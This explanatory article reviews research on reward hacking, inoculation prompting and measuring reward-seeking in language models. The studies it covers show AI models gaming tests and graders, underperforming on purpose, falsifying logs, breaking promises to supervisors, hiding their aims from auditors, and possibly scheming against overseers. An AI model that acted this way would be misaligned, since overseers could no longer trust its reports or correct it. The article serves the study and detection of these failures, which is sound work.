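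In another test, the training data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when asked in that format. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of them almost never gave that name when they had no system prompt. With the training prompt restored, they gave it nearly every time, and several gave it often even when told *never* to adopt unexpected characters. The wording of the inoculation prompt matters, since a different one left far fewer prompts that triggered the behavior.

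Diluting the insecure code with good data has the same weakness as inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% good conversations. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 22% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked for a format that resembled code.

Anthropic's training differed in ways that may have helped. Its model learned from its own answers, with its reasoning included. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own false answers to trivia questions instead of another model's, misalignment under the original prompt fell from 21.6% to 11.6%. When they trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on another model's answers, the rate was 3.1% with that model's reasoning included and 6.3% with it removed. Neither experiment used reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which did use it, found that two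 models hacked almost every time with the training prompt and almost never without it.

Africa and Holmes tried to stop users from typing the trigger. They replaced the English prompt with a new token, taught the model what the token meant, and removed the token before anyone used the model. In one test, the English prompt produced misaligned answers 32% of the time in models trained with the best ordinary inoculation method, and 0.1% of the time in models trained with theirs. The method also worked on reward hacking but failed on sycophancy, where suppressing a habit isn't enough because the model also has to correct the user. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* similarly reports that inoculation rarely produces real corrections.

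The new token hides the misconduct without deleting it. Africa and Holmes gave an attacker access to the model's weights and let a search program write the system prompt. The misconduct returned almost as strongly as with an English inoculation prompt on one model, about half as strongly on another, and not at all on the third.

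## When the model learns the grader instead of the purpose, and how to measure it

An agent that knows exactly what causes its reward also knows how its grader works. In the warehouse, a robot could use this knowledge whether it was trying to move goods or to fill the camera's picture.

Suppose a grader rewards what its designers want in 95 tasks out of 100 and rewards something else in the other five. A policy that always serves the designers' purpose earns 0.95 per task on average, and one that always satisfies the grader earns 1. If the designers repair the grader, both policies earn 1. Training then no longer favours the policy that satisfies the grader, but does nothing to remove it.

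*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader, which may be a training grader, a test grader or a monitor. The paper leaves open whether the model values approval for its own sake or as a means to some further end, such as avoiding modification. The same team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model can habitually switch off difficult tests without representing a grader, and a reward-seeker may never hack if its grader is sound.

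### Why different motives can earn the same reward

The *behavioral selection model*, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2025, predicts an AI's motives from what training selects for. It treats the AI's decisions as the product of many "cognitive patterns", computations inside the network that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence if the actions it favours lead training to strengthen it. A pattern counts as a motive if it favours whatever actions it predicts will bring about a certain outcome.

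The main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a reward model's score. In simplified form, the causal graph contains these paths:

- actions → correct tests passed → reward
- actions → faulty tests passed → reward
- actions → reward model's score → reward
- reward → influence after training → long-run outcomes, such as power

One judges a motive by finding it on the graph and asking how much pursuing it would raise the pattern's influence after training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task has nine correct tests and one faulty one, and the reward model gives up to 2 points.

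| Motive | Correct tests passed | Faulty tests passed | Reward model's score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the code the user needs | 9 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Earn as much reward as possible | 9 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Pass every test and impress the reward model | 9 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Get through training in order to gain power later | 9 | 1 | 2 | 12 |

Three motives earn 12, so training on that reward can't select between them, but they could lead to very different behaviour after training. An agent that wants reward, or something else closely tied to being selected, is a *fitness-seeker*. It would probably keep satisfying whatever seems to be grading it. An agent that wants power later is a *schemer*, and it may stop cooperating once it sees a good opportunity. An agent that wants to pass tests and impress reward models has a bundle of narrower drives that happen to fit its training.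 Depending on those drives, it may behave much as it did before, or it may behave badly.

Other considerations affect which motive emerges. A single general aim works in new environments where the agent has no suitable habit, which favours fitness-seeking and scheming over a bundle of drives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that scheming has a disadvantage because a schemer needs extra reasoning about when to stop pursuing reward. This reasoning never affects its behaviour in training, so training may not preserve it. One reason to expect scheming is that there are many more possible long-term goals than ways of seeking reward. Critics reply that counting goals means little unless one knows which goals a network learns easily.

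Training can also produce the intended motive even when that motive earns less reward. Training optimises imperfectly, and many models finish it without ever trying the hacks that would have earned reward. Text about the intended behaviour may also have made that motive prominent before the model received any rewards.

Redwood Research adds that a fitness-seeker might want something other than reward for the whole episode, such as the reward that follows each action, or deployment. An *honest test* could distinguish some of these aims. Developers truthfully offer a model control of its own training process in an isolated setting and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that wants reward now should accept if it trusts the offer, while one that wants to be deployed should decline because accepting would expose it. Training a model to decline is therefore risky, since it could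 teach a reward-seeker to distrust the offer or replace it with a model that hides its aims better.

Mallen later wrote that the model leaves out reflection and deliberation, which might be the main source of an AI's motives. It also leaves out how motives could spread and change after training, as copies of an AI share memories and communicate. The order of events in training matters too, because an agent punished early for a crude hack may never try a subtle version that would have succeeded.

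### Teaching a model what its graders reward

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) tested whether a model could generalise from particular rewards to whatever it believed its grader liked. The researchers invented 52 biases for the reward models used in training chatbots. For example, these reward models supposedly scored recipes higher if they contained chocolate and scored answers lower if they recommended seeing a doctor. The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic documents describing all 52 biases, then used demonstrations and reinforcement learning to teach it to exploit 47 of them.

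The model also began to exploit the other five, although no demonstration or reward had encouraged it to. One of the five was ending a poem with a verse about the poem. The documents alone had hardly changed the model's behaviour. When the researchers gave the rewards without the documents, the model showed these habits much less. The model seems to have learned from the rewards to do what reward models score highly, and from the documents what that was.

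Marks and colleagues also tested whether the model would act on new biases described in its prompt. The prompt contained several news articles, one reporting that reward models favour blocks of computer code, and a question about a different article on solar panels. The model sometimes put its answer in an unnecessary code block. To check that it wasn't just suggestible, they subtracted the effect of similar articles about the tastes of other groups, such as mathematicians. The difference was near zero before training with rewards began and rose as that training continued.

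In August 2026, Anthropic published *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* by Qi, Wright and colleagues, which Baines and colleagues cite in their work on midtraining. The training procedure was designed to produce a reward-seeking motive, so the paper shows that training can create this motive but not how often ordinary training does. Such deliberately trained models are useful because researchers can check a test for reward-seeking on models whose motive they already know.

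*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, June 2026) examines what a model learns before it starts to hack. The researchers used GRPO to train open models on programming problems with flawed tests. At intervals, they asked the model whether a given solution was right, whether the tests would accept it, and how a wrong solution could get through. In the main experiment, the model learned to answer these questions in that order, at about steps 27, 47 and 103. Sustained hacking began at about step 164.

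This knowledge helped predict later behaviour. Some checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, hacked less than 5% of the time but answered all three questions well. Twenty steps later, they hacked 37% of the time, while checkpoints that had started at 15–30% but scored poorly on the questions reached only 25%.

When Beigi and colleagues replaced the flawed reward tests with sound ones partway through training, hacking fell from 40% to 3%, but the model could still explain how to fool the old tests. When they brought the flawed tests back, sustained hacking returned after 22 steps.

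Knowledge of what a grader accepts can serve honest work as well as exploitation, since a careful programmer also needs to know what the tests check. Beigi and colleagues say a model can use this knowledge to satisfy both the tests and the task. They reduced hacking by 26 percentage points, with little loss of coding accuracy, by removing the corresponding patterns from the network's internal activity. But all of their training used programming problems with flaws they had chosen in advance.

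### Two copies with opposite beliefs

If a model is trying to satisfy its grader, changing what it believes about the grader should change its behaviour. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is an unreliable way to change that belief, because a capable model may suspect a test. In one transcript from Højmark and colleagues, a model favoured the users' preference over the one the prompt gave for the grader, because it expected the real graders to reward that. An observer who saw only the action would have thought the model was loyal to users.

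Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, change the belief with synthetic document fine-tuning instead. Their test has four steps:

1. Pick a neutral choice, such as single or double quotation marks in Python code, which work equally well.
2. Train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards double quotes and the developer wants single ones.
3. Train another copy on documents with those preferences swapped.
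4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often they use double quotes.

The *grader gap* is the difference between the two rates:

grader gap = rate(grader wants double, developer wants single) − rate(grader wants single, developer wants double)

The following rates are invented.

| Model's disposition | Double quotes when the grader wants double and the developer single | Double quotes when the grader wants single and the developer double | Grader gap |
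|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly follows the grader | 80% | 30% | +50 points |
| Mostly follows the developer | 35% | 75% | −40 points |
| Ignores both and likes double quotes | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Gives both equal weight | 55% | 55% | 0 |

Subtracting one rate from the other removes the effect of the model's default use of quotation marks. A difference of zero can mean either that neither party affects the model's output or that both affect it equally.

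The test includes an opposing party because of a problem Højmark and colleagues call *belief transfer*. If a model learns only that the grader rewards double quotes, it may infer that the developer likes them too, and use them for the developer's sake. An early version of the test, which presented one party's preference at a time, failed for this reason. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents about a fictional European law on coding style, reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and followed it.

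The documents describe what each party prefers but never show an AI acting on those preferences, because the model might imitate that AI. Each copy has two sets of about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens, each, so that both parties get equal space.

The researchers mostly report the gap in log-odds, where a rate p becomes ln(p / (1 − p)). This matters when a model nearly always does the same thing. Rises from 46% to 54% and from 90% to 98% are both 8 points, but the first is 0.32 in log-odds and the second is 1.69, because the second removes most of the remaining exceptions.

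### What changed during training

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, taken during reinforcement learning aimed at capability and before any safety training. They compared four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional European law) on three matters of coding style. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every pair of parties in both directions.

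Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model sided more with the grader as training went on, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python problems and on a test about broken promises, but weaker and mixed on two other tests that the researchers examined in detail.

Later checkpoints might simply have absorbed the documents better. The flat gaps between the other parties don't fully rule this out, because the model may have favoured the grader from the start, and better recall would mainly enlarge an existing preference. Højmark and colleagues separately examined this explanation and several others, including longer reasoning, and concluded that none adequately explained the trend. The result still comes from a single training run.

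They then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
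|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In the copies where the grader supposedly rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint kept its promise more often than the early one. Anyone who tested only those copies would conclude that training had made the model more honest.

Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate to well below its original level, perhaps because they mention honesty so often. The difference between the copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone. A second test, in which the model faces penalties unless it falsifies regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

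### Trying the test on models with known dispositions

To check that the test didn't always point to the grader, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the test correctly identified whom each version was trained to please every time. For the version trained to please the grader, for example, the gap between grader and users was 81 points on one coding choice.

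The version trained to please users was less convincing, because it still leaned slightly towards the grader on three other tests. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned that way, and the researchers' checks showed that this version had learned its disposition least well. But it had moved towards users compared with the original, so the test did detect the direction of the change.

Two models trained by Redwood Research provided a more independent check. Redwood had rewarded them for solutions that passed coding tests, and both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one coding choice, the average grader gap was 86 points for the trained version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap was 15 points for the trained version and 2 for the original. Redwood had separately judged that its gpt-oss-120b model had internalized the training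 more than its Kimi model. The documents never mentioned the cheating methods, so both models had apparently learned something broader than those methods.

The researchers had to revise the documents and training recipe many times before the test worked reliably. A new model might show no gap because it doesn't seek reward, or because it didn't absorb the documents. Models sometimes recall the implanted facts when asked about them but not while working on a complex task. The test also compares only the parties that the researchers name, so it could miss that a model follows something else more strongly, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. If the documents describe one party more convincingly than another, that could bias a single measurement, but it can't explain a change between checkpoints trained on the same documents.

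### What stated reasoning and good scores leave out

Reading a model's written reasoning seems a more direct way to find its motive. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, March 2026) studied this reasoning over the same stretch of o3's training. *Metagaming* means reasoning about grading or oversight that the task doesn't mention. A model that reasons about whether hidden tests will catch its shortcut is metagaming, even if it is wrong about the tests.

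During the run, metagaming became more common on both capability and alignment tests. On the alignment tests, the share of samples where the model suspected it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. The increase also occurred in a test where the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain it.

The reasoning still didn't reveal a clear motive. The model used "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably, and increasingly used words like "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever was judging it. In one example, it obeyed an instruction not to use code because a monitor would see if it did. In others, it both metagamed and misbehaved.

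Later training made the evidence harder to interpret. This table compares the late checkpoint with the o3 that OpenAI released.

| Test | Samples with metagaming | Samples with misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Underperforming on purpose | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

On the first test, OpenAI couldn't tell whether the released model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped putting its thoughts about the grader into words. Training directly against those thoughts could make them harder to detect without removing them.

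Other results confirm that written reasoning is incomplete. Højmark and colleagues report that, on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to please it in 39–42%. Beigi and colleagues found that a model's ordinary reasoning omitted about a third of the exploits the model could explain when asked. The model Marks and colleagues built had also learned to hide its aim. Three audit teams with access to its training data discovered the aim, but a fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed after more than 70 hours of work.

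Good scores on familiar tests also don't show a model's motive if the tests reward what the developers want. A low rate of cheating doesn't show it either. OpenAI saw very little successful reward hacking across o3's training environments while the grader gap was growing.

### Does adapting to a grader show a motive?

Some critics think this research reads too much purpose into what may be habit. One distinguishes between reflexes left by past rewards and the flexible pursuit of reward. In everyday use, a coding model may keep exaggerating its success after a user has plainly said they don't want this. If the model were trying to satisfy anyone, even an easily fooled judge, it should then change its behaviour. The critic sees the exaggeration as a habit that was rewarded in training and now persists without serving any goal.

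One of the researchers replied that models do adapt to what they believe a grader wants, citing the contrastive test. The critic accepted that result but still argued that how much a model adapts depends on the context and that ordinary use looks different. The researcher called this a much weaker claim than the original criticism implied. Both positions fit the data, because Højmark and colleagues claim only to measure reward-seeking on the tasks they test. Metagaming also appears to be rare in use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of the assistant's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic, although reviewers could only find reasoning that the model had written down.

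Critics of the idea of metagaming argue that any capable model will consider where its input came from, and that it can't know which of these thoughts the researchers regard as outside the task. They add that trying to avoid such thoughts could also count as metagaming. The researcher agreed that the concept is loose, but said that the clearest examples involve monitors and rewards not mentioned in the task. The study had described metagaming as harmless in itself, and did not find the villainous persona associated with emergent misalignment.

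Another objection is that the o3 checkpoints had received no safety training. Released models might follow their developers more, especially on more ordinary subjects than a company policy about quotation marks. But the original gpt-oss-120b was a released model, and it also tended to favour the grader. Anthropic also found signs in Claude Fable 5's internal activity that the model was tracking its grader. When the company suppressed these signals, the model earned less reward in training environments, but its behaviour changed mostly in style, with no striking increase in misconduct.

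The type of grader may also matter. One commenter suggests that much of a coding model's helpful behaviour comes from rewards based on detailed rubrics and realistic requests. A model can't easily guess what such a grader checks, so the simplest way to score well may be to do what the user wants. Developers could examine this by comparing grader gaps after training with simple tests and with detailed rubrics.

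Højmark and colleagues expect that future, more capable models could notice beliefs implanted by the documents and suppress the behaviour that would expose them. The method may work partly because developers haven't yet trained models against it.

How much the test shows about motives depends on the definition of a motive. In the behavioral selection model, a motive is just a description of which actions a system favours, so a large grader gap shows a motive by definition, at least on the tasks tested. A stricter definition would require the model to find new ways of getting reward and to give up other things for it. The quotation-mark results show a habit changing with a belief, but the documents described what users in general prefer, so the model wasn't overriding a request from its current user. The broken promises are stronger evidence, because the model broke its word to a supervisor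 far more often when it believed the grader would approve. A proper test would go further and check whether the model takes control of its reward in a way that training never taught it.
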